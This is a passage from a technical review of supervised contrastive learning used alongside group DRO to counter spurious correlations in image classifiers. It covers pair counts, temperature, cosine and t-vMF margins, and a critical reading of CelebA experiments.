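Khosla and colleagues instead trained the backbone and projection head on the contrastive loss alone, then froze the backbone and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs. Under their procedure, group weights on the classification loss would affect only the linear classifier, not the features the backbone extracts from an image.

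The contrastive loss favours embeddings in which all examples of a class coincide. Applied directly to $h_i$, it would push the backbone to drop every difference within a class, including some that help with classification. A projection head can drop those differences from its output while leaving them in $h_i$. Khosla and colleagues use a head that maps 2,048 numbers to 128, and they discard it after training, so the finished model is no larger than an ordinary one.

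This protection is a drawback for spurious correlations, because the projection head could also remove the background while $h_i$ keeps it, and the classification head takes $h_i$ as input. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using no projection head. They scale the backbone's outputs to length 1 for the contrastive loss and pass the unscaled outputs to the classifier. The penalty then acts on the direction of the classifier's input vector but not on its length, which the classifier can still use.

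### A queue of stored embeddings

The loss can compare an anchor only with embeddings held in memory, and large batches need a lot of memory. A queue stores the embeddings of earlier batches so that they can be compared too. Kutsuna uses Momentum Contrast (MoCo), in which a second copy of the network computes the stored embeddings. The copy's parameters are a moving average of the trained network's, so embeddings from different steps remain comparable. The queue holds 65,536 embeddings, which take up about 34 megabytes if each has 128 numbers.

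Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% on ImageNet with a batch of 256 and a memory of 8,192 embeddings, slightly more than the 78.7% they got with a batch of 6,144 and no memory. With more comparisons, an anchor is also more likely to be paired with a distant positive or a close negative.

The queue makes a larger difference for a rare group. A random batch of 128 CelebA images contains on average 1.1 images of blond men, and about a third of batches contain none. A queue of 65,536 random images would contain about 560, which makes cross-group comparisons available at every step. If the batches are balanced by group, the queue is too, and it then holds about 16,400 embeddings of blond men. The training set has only 1,387 images of blond men, so each would appear about 12 times, cropped or mirrored differently.

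### Three places for the group weights

Group weights can enter the joint objective through the classification loss, the batch sampler or the contrastive loss itself.

Weights on the classification loss alone, such as $q_g$ above, leave the contrastive term unchanged. The batch sampler affects both losses because it determines which examples are in each batch, and so which ones the contrastive loss compares. Kutsuna combines weighting and sampling by running group DRO on batches with equal numbers of examples from each group.

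Weights in the contrastive loss can apply to anchors or to pairs. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) multiplies an anchor's classification loss and contrastive loss by the same inverse-frequency weight for the anchor's demographic group. *SpurCon* weights some positive pairs more heavily than others. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) adds group-wise normalisation to the loss and reports fairer predictions with little drop in accuracy.

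How much the choice matters follows from counting pairs. In CelebA's training set, 5.7% of the blond people are men. If batches are random, the chance that two blond people differ in gender is

$$2 \times 0.057 \times 0.943 = 10.8\%.$$

Another 88.9% of the pairs consist of two women and 0.3% of two men. If every batch has equally many blond men and blond women, half of the pairs cross groups. The same calculation for other classes gives:

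| Class | Share with the rarer attribute | Cross-group pairs, random batches | Cross-group pairs, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | 5.7% | 10.8% | 50% |
| CelebA, not blond | 48.3% | 49.9% | 50% |
| Waterbirds, either class | 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Colored MNIST, each class | 0.5% (four colours together) | 1.0% | 80% |

Weighting only the classification loss by group does not change the figures for random batches, so majority pairs still dominate the contrastive term. However large $q_g$ becomes for blond men, nearly nine in ten positive pairs in the blond class still join two women, and these pairs do not train the network to ignore gender. This conclusion is derived from the formulas rather than from experiments.

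On Waterbirds, the negatives add to the problem. For a waterbird on water in a random batch, 95% of the positives share its background and 95% of the negatives have the other one. A network can therefore lower the contrastive loss substantially by embedding images according to background, which the group weights are supposed to prevent.

Weights on anchors or pairs can correct the proportions without changing the sampler. If blond men and blond women have equal total weight as anchors, half of the weighted pairs cross groups, because 94.3% of a man's positives are women and 5.7% of a woman's are men. Multiplying the weight of every cross-group pair by about 8.3 has the same effect. Neither correction helps in a batch with no blond men. In a batch with one, a large part of the loss depends on a single photograph. A balanced sampler or a queue gives a steadier signal. In Linghu and colleagues'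 own task, anchor weights cannot produce cross-group pairs, because two photographs of the same person belong to the same demographic group.

Counting pairs somewhat overstates the majority's dominance, because positives farther from the anchor pull on it harder. For example, if the anchor is a blond woman in a random batch of 128, her positives might be 17 women and one man. With the temperature again at 0.5, and cosines to the anchor of 0.9 for the women, 0.3 for the man and 0 for the negatives, the man accounts for 18% of the total attraction, though he is only 5.6% of the positives. Once the women's cosine reaches 0.99, he accounts for 44%. The imbalance is worst early in training and shrinks as the majority group's embeddings converge.

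In *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) study an idealised case in which the embeddings are free variables with no negative entries. They prove that, at the lowest possible loss, all examples of a class have the same embedding, however unequal the class sizes. This includes examples from different groups, however few cross-group pairs there are. The theorem applies to the embeddings of training examples, not to those of new images. They also found that embeddings came much less close to the arrangement that minimises the loss when the batches were the same in every epoch than when they were reshuffled. The loss does not directly pull together examples that never share a batch.

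Experimental results are consistent with the pair counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their method that chose positives and negatives by label alone, alongside an unweighted classification loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, no better than ERM's 62.6%. The estimated mutual information between embeddings and background, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, was 0.48, compared with 0.002 when they chose pairs that crossed the inferred groups. *SpurCon* tested plain SupCon on synthetic images with the same 95% correlation as Waterbirds and got 61.2% on the worst group, compared with 80.7% when cross-group pairs had extra weight. A direct test would keep a group-weighted classification loss fixed and change only the pairs, which neither comparison does.

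Balancing the batches by group also changes the balance between classes. Blond people make up 15% of CelebA's training images but half of a group-balanced batch. This may help by itself, because *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) reports that SupCon embeddings collapse to a single point when one of two classes dominates the data. So a gain from balanced sampling might not come from the cross-group pairs.

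The sampler also repeats images. In one pass of 162,770 balanced draws, each image of a blond man appears about 29 times and each image of a blond woman fewer than twice. Half of the blond pairs now cross groups, but every cross-group pair includes one of the same 1,387 images of men, whose embeddings a large network may memorise.

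## Cosine similarity, temperature and margins

The worked examples in the previous section used cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.5. Both choices affect how strongly the contrastive loss pulls on the representation of a waterbird on land, and whether it keeps pulling once the network has separated the classes.

### What the cosine leaves out

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on the angle $\theta$ between them:

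$$a\cdot b = \|a\|\,\|b\|\cos\theta.$$

The cosine drops the lengths, so it always lies between −1 and 1. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

and distance and cosine then rank all pairs in the same order. For vectors of other lengths, the dot product, the cosine and the distance can each pick a different nearest neighbour. Here are three invented embeddings, compared with an anchor of length 1:

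| Embedding | Length | Cosine | Dot product | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.40 | **1.20** | 7.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.0** |
| C | 2 | **0.55** | 1.10 | 2.8 |

Once positives score higher than negatives, a network can lower a contrastive loss based on the raw dot product by lengthening the embeddings, without turning any of them towards its positives. Doubling the length of every embedding, for example, quadruples every dot product. Euclidean distance has a similar problem, because the network can always move the classes further apart. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026) prove in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* that only one arrangement of the embeddings, apart from rotations and reflections, minimises SupCon with cosine similarity, provided that there are at least as many dimensions as classes. With squared distance, many different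 arrangements can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest value.

An embedding's length can also carry useful information. In *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, Feng and Watanabe (2026) trained text-retrieval models with different similarity measures. When they fine-tuned Contriever, a model pretrained for retrieval, it scored 41.0 on the BEIR benchmark with the cosine, 43.5 with the dot product, and 44.0 when they removed only the query's length. When they started from a general language model and used 82,000 training examples, it scored 42.6 with the cosine and 15.4 with the dot product. They predict that the cosine suits tasks in which the two inputs can swap roles, and this held in all three families of such tasks they tried. They did not test SupCon, but its inputs can also swap roles, since any two examples with the same label serve as each other's positives.

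### A gradient that only rotates

As before, $w_i$ is the network's output and $z_i$ the same vector scaled to length 1. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $w_i$ and $w_j$, the gradient of their cosine is

$$\frac{\partial \cos\varphi}{\partial w_i} = \frac{z_j - (\cos\varphi)\, z_i}{\|w_i\|}.$$

The dot product of the numerator with $z_i$ is $\cos\varphi - \cos\varphi = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w_i$. A very small step along the gradient therefore rotates $w_i$ without stretching it. The gradient's magnitude is $\sin\varphi/\|w_i\|$, where $\sin\varphi$ is the factor $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ from the previous section.

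Steps of ordinary size lengthen the vector slightly because they are perpendicular to it. With two embeddings 60° apart and a step size of 0.5, one step turns a $w_i$ of length 1 by 23° and lengthens it to 1.09. If $w_i$ has length 10, one step turns it by only 0.25°, because the gradient is ten times smaller and a given sideways movement turns a vector ten times as long by about a tenth of the angle. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) prove that one step of size $\gamma$ on two embeddings of length $\rho$ raises their cosine by less than $2\gamma\sin^2\varphi/\rho^2$. Training on the cosine therefore lengthens the embeddings, which slows further training.

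This may affect rare and common examples differently. Draganov and colleagues ran a simulation with a supervised contrastive loss in which the most common class made up about half the data, the next about a quarter, and so on. The common classes ended up with longer embeddings. They did not test whether the same happens to groups within a class, but if it does, the embeddings of waterbirds on land would stay shorter than those of waterbirds on water, and the loss would change their direction more easily. Weight decay should limit the growth by keeping the parameters small, but Kutsuna's default settings don't include it.

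### How temperature distributes the force

If two examples have cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 to the anchor, their exponentiated similarities at temperature $\tau$ differ by a factor of $e^{0.4/\tau}$, which is about 1.5 at $\tau = 1$ and about 55 at $\tau = 0.1$. Temperature affects how the loss distributes repulsion among the negatives in the same way. In the previous section's example, the anchor, a waterbird on water, had a cosine of 0.5 to a landbird on water and −0.2 to a landbird on land. The last column omits the factor $\sin\varphi$, which does not depend on temperature.

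| Temperature | Ratio of exponentials, cosines 0.9 and 0.5 | Landbird on water's share of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 99.9% |

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, analysed the two extremes of temperature for contrastive learning without labels. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the negative closest to the anchor matters, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, all negatives count equally. A model trained on the zero-temperature limit learned nothing useful. The infinite-temperature limit did much worse than the ordinary loss, but became competitive when they kept only the negatives closest to each anchor. The emphasis on difficult negatives therefore seems to account for much of the loss's success. A very low temperature has another drawback in their setting, because the closest "negative"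 is often another image of the same kind. SupCon avoids this by using labels.

The weights on the negatives have the same exponential form as the group weights in group DRO, with similarity in place of loss. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the connection exact for a version of the loss with only negatives in the denominator. They prove that minimising it amounts to minimising similarity to the worst-case mixture of negatives, among all mixtures within some distance $r$ of the actual one. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The temperature sets this radius, approximately by

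$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{V}{2r}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the negatives' similarities. If their standard deviation is 0.2, then $r$ is 0.02 at $\tau = 1$ and 2 at $\tau = 0.1$. For comparison, spreading all the weight evenly over 98% of the negatives gives a divergence of 0.02, and spreading it over 14% of them gives a divergence of 2.

The combined objective thus contains two worst-case problems, one over groups and one over negatives. The second weights images individually, however, so a mislabelled photograph can receive a lot of weight. Wu and colleagues list sensitivity to outliers and excessive weight on difficult negatives as weaknesses of the loss.

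Temperature also changes the strength of the contrastive loss, because its gradient carries a factor of $1/\tau$. Khosla and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$ and multiplied the loss by $\tau$ during training to cancel this factor. Kutsuna normally used $\tau = 1$, and kept the coefficient on the loss at 1 when varying the temperature. In that setup, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 concentrates the gradient on fewer pairs and can also make it up to ten times stronger relative to that of the classification loss. Either effect could explain why worst-group accuracy fell at $\tau = 0.1$ and rose at $\tau = 10$ in these runs.

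### The lowest value the loss can reach

Because the cosine is bounded, so is the loss. With one positive of similarity $s_p$ and $N$ negatives of similarities $s_k$, the loss in Kutsuna's version is

$$\log\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{(s_k - s_p)/\tau}\right) \;\ge\; \log\left(1 + N e^{-2/\tau}\right),$$

since no $s_k$ is below −1 and $s_p$ is at most 1. Two classes can reach this bound if each shrinks to a single point and the two points lie opposite each other.

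Three or more classes cannot all be opposite one another. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are unit vectors for $K$ classes and $\bar c$ is the average cosine between two of them, then

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_k \mu_k\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,\bar c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c \ge -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For the five classes of Colored MNIST, the average cosine between classes can go no lower than −0.25. The largest possible gap between positives and negatives shrinks from 2 to $K/(K-1)$, and the lowest loss becomes $\log(1 + N e^{-K/((K-1)\tau)})$. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove the corresponding result for the original SupCon formula with classes of equal size. For an anchor with $P$ positives in its batch, the floor is

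$$\log\left(P + N e^{-K/((K-1)\tau)}\right),$$

and the embeddings reach it only if every class shrinks to a point and all pairs of classes have the same cosine. In the four-example batch of the previous section this gives 0.71, slightly more than the 0.69 for an anchor whose negatives have no weight at all.

Vock and colleagues show that when there are more than two classes and their sizes are unequal, SupCon places the smaller classes closer together. They can restore equal spacing by giving pairs from different classes a small positive weight instead of zero.

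The network may also prevent the loss from reaching its lowest value. Graf and colleagues point out that a standard ResNet ends in a step that sets negative numbers to zero, so no two of its outputs can be more than 90° apart. A contrastive loss applied directly to these outputs, without a projection head, cannot go below $\log(1 + N e^{-1/\tau})$.

With Kutsuna's queue of 65,536 embeddings and balanced classes, an anchor has about 32,768 negatives. If all cosines are equal, as in a network that has learned nothing, the loss per positive is $\log(32{,}769) = 10.40$ at any temperature. The lowest possible loss is 10.20 at $\tau = 10$, 8.40 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.00007 at $\tau = 0.1$.

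Research on face recognition treats a high minimum loss as a defect. The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) reports that a classification loss on unit-length features and weights gets stuck at a very high value unless the features are scaled up, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. *CosFace* (2018) gives a minimum scale for a given number of classes and desired confidence, and *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) derives the lowest classification loss for a given scale. The same reasoning applies to SupCon, where the temperature must be below about 0.13 for a positive to outweigh 32,768 negatives by 99 to 1.

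A high floor could be an advantage for a regulariser. The loss pulls on each positive with a strength proportional to $(1-\pi)/\tau$, where $\pi$ is that positive's share of the denominator. At $\tau = 1$ this share cannot exceed 1 in 4,436, so every positive still receives over 99.9% of the full coefficient at the end of training, and only the factor $\sin\varphi$ gets smaller. The pull of the classification loss weakens as soon as the network fits its training data. At $\tau = 0.1$ the pull of the contrastive loss weakens too. If the negatives have a cosine of −0.5, a positive at 0.9 receives 2.7% of the full coefficient.

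A positive at 0.3 still receives 92% of it. A low temperature therefore concentrates the pull on distant positives, many of which are probably cross-group pairs, while a high temperature pulls steadily on all positives. The formulas don't show which is better for the worst group.

### Two losses that go by the name of cosine

The "cosine form" of a supervised contrastive loss can mean two different things. One is SupCon with the cosine inside its exponentials, which is the standard version and the one described so far. The other is a plain penalty on pairs with the same label,

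$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of same-label pairs in the batch. This attraction-only penalty has no negatives and no temperature. It equals half the average squared distance between the unit-length embeddings, and apart from constants it is what remains of SupCon without the term that pushes examples apart.

Used on its own, the penalty can be reduced to zero by a useless network that gives every image the same embedding, whatever the labels. Methods that learn from unlabelled images by attraction alone have the same problem. Draganov and colleagues describe how two of them, BYOL and SimSiam, avoid it by updating only one member of each pair.

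A classification loss can also prevent this collapse. If all embeddings coincide, the classifier must give every image the same probabilities. With two equally common classes, the lowest possible average loss is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per image, reached by predicting 50% for each class. A network that separates the classes and maps each one to a single point can bring both the classification loss and the penalty close to zero, so total collapse is never the best solution, however large the penalty's coefficient.

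The penalty works only if it acts on the vectors that the classifier uses. A separate projection head, which gets no gradient from the classification loss, could output a constant, which would bring the penalty to zero without changing the backbone's features. SupCon prevents this because its negatives raise the loss when the output is constant.

Even when the penalty acts on the classifier's own input, cosine similarity ignores the length of the embeddings. All embeddings could point in the same direction, with length 3 for blond people and length 1 for everyone else. A classifier with a threshold at 2 would then make no errors, and the penalty would be zero. The length could encode gender in the same way, so embeddings can still encode the spurious attribute when the penalty is low.

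The attraction-only penalty also weights distant positives less than SupCon does. In the earlier batch, with 17 blond women at a cosine of 0.9 from the anchor and one blond man at 0.3, the man accounted for 18% of SupCon's attraction at $\tau = 0.5$. Under the penalty, the pull depends only on $\sin\varphi$, and his share is 11%.

### The t-vMF similarity

A margin is the minimum amount by which positives must be closer to the anchor than negatives. For one positive and one negative, Khosla and colleagues relate SupCon to a triplet loss with a margin of $2\tau$ in squared distance. The comparison is loose because they assume that the positive is much closer to the anchor than the negative, but also use an approximation that holds only when the two similarities are nearly equal. Kutsuna creates a margin more directly by measuring similarity to positives and negatives on different scales.

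The scales come from the t-vMF similarity, which Kobayashi proposed in 2021. Its starting point is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\kappa(1-\cos\theta)}$. The t-vMF version replaces the exponential with a function that falls off more slowly at large angles, much as Student's t distribution does for the normal:

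$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

This function goes from 1 at 0° to $1/(1+2\kappa)$ at 180°. Stretching it so that it goes from 1 to −1, like the cosine, gives

$$\phi_\kappa = 2\,\frac{f(\theta)-f(180^\circ)}{1-f(180^\circ)} - 1 = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{1+\kappa(1-\cos\theta)} - 1.$$

The parameter $\kappa$ must be greater than −1/2 to keep the denominator positive. At $\kappa = 0$ the formula reduces to the cosine. A positive $\kappa$ lowers the similarity at every angle between 0° and 180°, and a negative $\kappa$ raises it.

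Kutsuna uses a larger parameter for positives, $\kappa_p$, than for negatives, $\kappa_n$. To have only one number to tune, Kutsuna sets $\kappa_n = -\alpha$, with $\alpha$ at least 0 and below 0.5, and requires a positive and a negative at a right angle to the anchor to have opposite scores. The similarity at a right angle is $-\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, so the condition is

$$\frac{\kappa_p}{1+\kappa_p} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \kappa_p = \frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

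For $\alpha = 0.15$, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.214 and $\kappa_n$ is −0.15. A positive at a right angle to the anchor then scores $1/1.214 - 1 = -0.18$, and a negative at the same angle scores $1/0.85 - 1 = +0.18$. The ordinary cosine would give both 0. The positive therefore has to be closer to the anchor than the negative to get the same score.

How much closer follows from rearranging the definition:

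$$\frac{1-\phi_\kappa}{1+\phi_\kappa} = (1+2\kappa)\tan^2\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

Setting the two similarities equal, with $\psi_p$ and $\psi_n$ for the anchor's angles to the positive and the negative, gives

$$\tan\frac{\psi_p}{2} = (1-2\alpha)\tan\frac{\psi_n}{2}.$$

A fixed angular margin works differently. ArcFace, a face-recognition method, adds a constant $m$ to the angle between an image and its correct class, with $m = 0.5$ radians, or 28.6°. Kutsuna also tested this idea in SupCon, replacing the cosine for positives with $\cos(\psi_p + m)$. The table shows how close a positive must be to match a negative's score:

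| Angle to the negative | Angle to the positive, $\alpha = 0.15$ | Margin, $\alpha = 0.15$ | Angle to the positive, fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 21.2° | 8.8° | 1.4° |
| 60° | 44.0° | 16.0° | 31.4° |
| 90° | 70.0° | 20.0° | 61.4° |
| 120° | 101.0° | 19.0° | 91.4° |
| 150° | 138.1° | 11.9° | 121.4° |

The t-vMF margin narrows as the angle approaches 0° or 180°, so a positive can always match a negative's score. With the fixed margin, no positive can match a negative that lies within 28.6° of the anchor. Raising $\alpha$ widens the t-vMF margin. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a positive must be within 23° of the anchor to match a negative at 90°.

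### What the margin changes in practice

Kutsuna attributes the method's regularising effect to this margin. But the contrastive loss is smooth, so its gradient doesn't change abruptly at the angle where the two scores are equal. At $\tau = 1$ with 32,768 negatives, the pull on a positive is nearly at full strength on both sides of that angle. Subtracting a constant from every positive's similarity would also create a margin, as *CosFace* does for classification and ε-SupInfoNCE does for contrastive learning, but in Kutsuna's setting it would leave the gradient almost unchanged.

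The t-vMF similarity also changes how steeply the score rises as a positive approaches the anchor:

$$\frac{d\phi_\kappa}{d\cos\theta} = \frac{1+2\kappa}{\big(1+\kappa(1-\cos\theta)\big)^2}.$$

Multiplying this slope by $\sin\theta$ gives the pull on a positive at $\tau = 1$, for an anchor output of length 1 and a large number of negatives:

| Cosine to the positive | Ordinary cosine | t-vMF, $\alpha = 0.15$ | Fixed margin of 0.5 |
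|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

With $\alpha = 0.15$, the loss pulls about 40% harder on positives that are already close, but only 8% harder on one at a cosine of 0.3. The slope is mirrored for negatives, so the loss keeps pushing harder on those already nearly opposite the anchor. Both changes make each class more compact and widen the gap between classes, but neither singles out cross-group pairs. The ratio of the pull on a positive at 0.3 to the pull on one at 0.9 falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

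The slopes may also explain why Kutsuna found little difference from the ordinary cosine when positives and negatives used the same $\kappa$. A shared $\kappa > 0$ strengthens the pull on close positives by a factor of up to $1+2\kappa$, but weakens the push on nearly opposite negatives by the same factor.

The fixed margin changes the slope even more. Its pull on a positive is proportional to $\sin(\psi_p + m)$, which is still 0.48 when the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction, so the loss keeps pulling on a class's embeddings even after they align. For positives more than 151° from the anchor, the sign reverses and the loss pushes them further away. Few pairs are likely to be that far apart, but any that are may well be cross-group pairs. On CelebA, Kutsuna got a higher worst-group accuracy with $\alpha = 0.15$ than with any of the three fixed margins tested, although all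 three improved on SupCon with the ordinary cosine.

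## Tests of the contrastive loss added to group DRO

Kutsuna's CelebA experiment is the most direct test of what a contrastive loss adds to group DRO. The gain depended on the version of DRO and the margin, and might have been much smaller if training had stopped earlier.

### The CelebA experiment

Kutsuna trained the 18-layer network from random weights to recognise blond hair, using group-balanced batches for 50 epochs. One DRO loss, Robust-DRO, is the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. The other, CVaR-DRO, also gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses, but caps the weight that any group can receive. Kutsuna tested each loss with a fixed learning rate and with one that decayed during training.

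The experiment also compared the contrastive loss with three other regularisers: weight decay, stochastic depth (which skips randomly chosen layers during training) and RandAugment (which randomly distorts the training images). The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set after the last epoch, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs. It shows weight decay and stochastic depth at the strongest setting tested for each, and the margin version of SupCon at its best setting, $\alpha = 0.15$.

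| Added to the DRO loss | Robust, fixed rate | CVaR, fixed rate | Robust, decaying rate | CVaR, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4 ± 3.8 | 67.6 ± 8.0 | 50.2 ± 2.7 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| SupCon, cosine | 74.9 ± 5.4 | 73.4 ± 4.2 | 65.0 ± 2.1 | 71.2 ± 3.2 |
| SupCon, margin | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 85.4 ± 4.8 | 88.4 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 1.5 |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 82.3 ± 5.0 | 61.3 ± 13.8 | 87.3 ± 2.5 | 89.0 ± 1.4 |
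| Stochastic depth, 0.5 | 82.8 ± 5.0 | 85.8 ± 5.2 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 88.6 ± 0.8 |
| RandAugment | 78.3 ± 4.5 | 87.3 ± 1.6 | 76.6 ± 1.0 | 90.1 ± 1.1 |

With a decaying learning rate, the ordinary cosine loss raised Robust-DRO by 14.8 points. The standard error, calculated from the spread over the runs, is about 1.5 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same loss lowered CVaR-DRO by 2.1 points, also with a standard error of about 1.5, which is compatible with no effect. The pattern was similar with the fixed learning rate, with a clear gain of 20.5 points for Robust-DRO and an uncertain gain of 5.9 for CVaR-DRO.

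CVaR-DRO started from a higher accuracy, 73.3%, but the margin version still added 15.9 points to it. The cosine version therefore had plenty of room to improve accuracy more than it did.

With a decaying learning rate, the margin version beat weight decay by 1.1 points for Robust-DRO and 0.3 for CVaR-DRO, both within the noise. The test set has only about 180 blond men, usually the worst group, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by 0.56 points, and a lead of 1.1 points amounts to two photographs. A different sample of 180 blond men could shift an accuracy of 88% by two or three points. The standard deviations don't include this variation because every run used the same test images.

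With Robust-DRO and a decaying rate, the strongest weight decay improved worst-group accuracy almost as much as the margin did and reduced overall accuracy less. Overall accuracy was 95.3% for DRO alone, 95.2% with the cosine loss, 93.0% with the strongest weight decay and 91.5% with the margin. With CVaR-DRO, weight decay and the margin both gave an overall accuracy of about 91.3%, and RandAugment had higher worst-group and overall accuracy than either.

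Averaged over the four columns of the table, the margin version still comes first, at 86.9%, followed by stochastic depth at 85.0%, RandAugment at 83.1% and weight decay at 80.0%. Weight decay ranks this low mainly because of the column for CVaR-DRO with a fixed rate. Its overall accuracy there was only 68.6%, so the network did poorly on the task in general.

These regularisers were tested as alternatives, and no run combined the contrastive loss with weight decay. The experiment therefore shows that a contrastive loss can replace weight decay, but not whether it helps a group DRO model that already has enough weight decay.

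### How the settings were chosen

Kutsuna reports the test accuracy of every setting and does not describe choosing settings on validation data. Picking the best of four values of $\alpha$ from these test results somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Picking the best settings of the methods it is compared with has the same effect, though RandAugment had only one setting and weight decay had three. With a decaying learning rate, the strongest of the three weight decays did best, so an even stronger one might have done better.

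A second CelebA task is a fairer test, because one can reuse the settings that did best on the first. The label is whether the person is smiling, and the spurious attribute is a slightly open mouth. The smallest group is about 12% of the images, compared with under 1% for blond men in the first task. The table shows the average worst-group accuracy over the same four combinations of DRO loss and learning rate.

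| Added to the DRO loss | Hair task | Smiling task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.4 | 83.3 |
| SupCon, cosine | 71.1 | 85.3 |
| SupCon, margin, $\alpha = 0.15$ | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 80.0 | 64.2 |
| Stochastic depth, 0.5 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| RandAugment | 83.1 | 68.6 |

The margin setting chosen on hair colour beat DRO alone by 3.0 points on smiling, although stochastic depth did a point better than the margin. The settings chosen the same way for weight decay and RandAugment did badly on smiling, and some of their runs failed almost completely. Weaker weight decay (0.0001) averaged 85.6%. The best $\alpha$ for smiling was 0.05, which averaged 87.6%, so the margin needs some tuning, but a poor choice of $\alpha$ did far less damage than a poor choice of weight decay.

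The cosine loss again helped Robust-DRO but not CVaR-DRO. With a decaying learning rate, Robust-DRO rose from 79.3% to 84.1% and CVaR-DRO from 86.2% to 86.5%. With a fixed rate, CVaR-DRO fell from 88.0% to 86.1%. The difference between the two DRO losses appears in both tasks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the 180 blond men, but nobody seems to have explained it.

### Temperature, coefficient and margin

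In these runs, the cosine loss had a temperature and coefficient of 1, and these values may not suit it. Kutsuna therefore changed one setting at a time on the hair task, using Robust-DRO and a decaying learning rate. DRO alone reached 50.2% in this setup.

| Version of SupCon | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cosine, temperature 1, coefficient 1 | 65.0 ± 2.1 |
| Coefficient 5 | 73.9 ± 1.3 |
| Coefficient 10 | 76.1 ± 2.3 |
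| Temperature 0.1 | 43.6 ± 1.0 |
| Temperature 10 | 76.8 ± 4.2 |
| Fixed margin, 0.1 radians | 81.0 ± 1.1 |
| Fixed margin, 0.3 radians | 81.8 ± 5.3 |
| Fixed margin, 0.5 radians | 83.1 ± 4.4 |
| t-vMF margin, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 79.6 ± 2.8 |
| t-vMF margin, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 83.8 ± 4.7 |
| t-vMF margin, $\alpha = 0.15$ | 88.4 ± 1.0 |
| t-vMF margin, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 85.8 ± 1.5 |

At a temperature of 0.1, a common choice elsewhere, the contrastive loss made accuracy 6.7 points lower than with no contrastive loss. Lowering the temperature both strengthens the gradient and concentrates it on a few pairs. Raising the loss's coefficient to 10 makes the gradient ten times stronger without concentrating it, and this raised accuracy by 11 points. Too strong a gradient is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop at 0.1, and concentration is a more likely cause.

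The result at a temperature of 10 fits this reading. The gradient at that temperature is about ten times weaker than at 1 and almost evenly spread over the negatives, yet accuracy rose by nearly 12 points. A steady pull on all positives seems to have helped the worst group more than a pull concentrated on the distant positives, even though many of those are probably cross-group pairs. These results come from one dataset, one network and a queue in which the same 1,387 blond men recur many times, so other setups could well behave differently.

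No run combined a temperature of 10 with a higher coefficient. Accuracy was still rising at the largest coefficient and the highest temperature tested, so the cosine loss's best accuracy in this setting is unknown. It would have to rise another 12 points to match the best margin.

Adding a margin clearly helped, since even the smallest fixed margin beat every version without one. The evidence that the t-vMF form is better than a fixed margin is weaker, because it comes largely from $\alpha = 0.15$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the t-vMF form did about as well as the best fixed margin, and at 0.05 it did worse than all three fixed margins. Accuracy was also still rising at the largest fixed margin, so a larger one might have done better.

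### Early stopping and pretraining

All the CelebA figures above were measured after the last epoch. In Kutsuna's training curves, worst-group accuracy falls during training under DRO alone but not with the margin version. Much of the gap in the tables is therefore accuracy that DRO reached earlier and then lost. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data would have avoided part of that loss without a contrastive term.

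How large a part is uncertain, because the tables don't include the peak. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO reached 88.3% on the same hair task after one epoch, about the same as the margin version's 88.4% after 50. The comparison is loose because their network was larger and pretrained, but it suggests that 50.2% is a poor estimate of what group DRO can do on CelebA, and that the margin version's 38-point advantage would be very small against a well-tuned baseline.

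A method that doesn't need early stopping can still be useful, because it depends less on a validation set with group labels.

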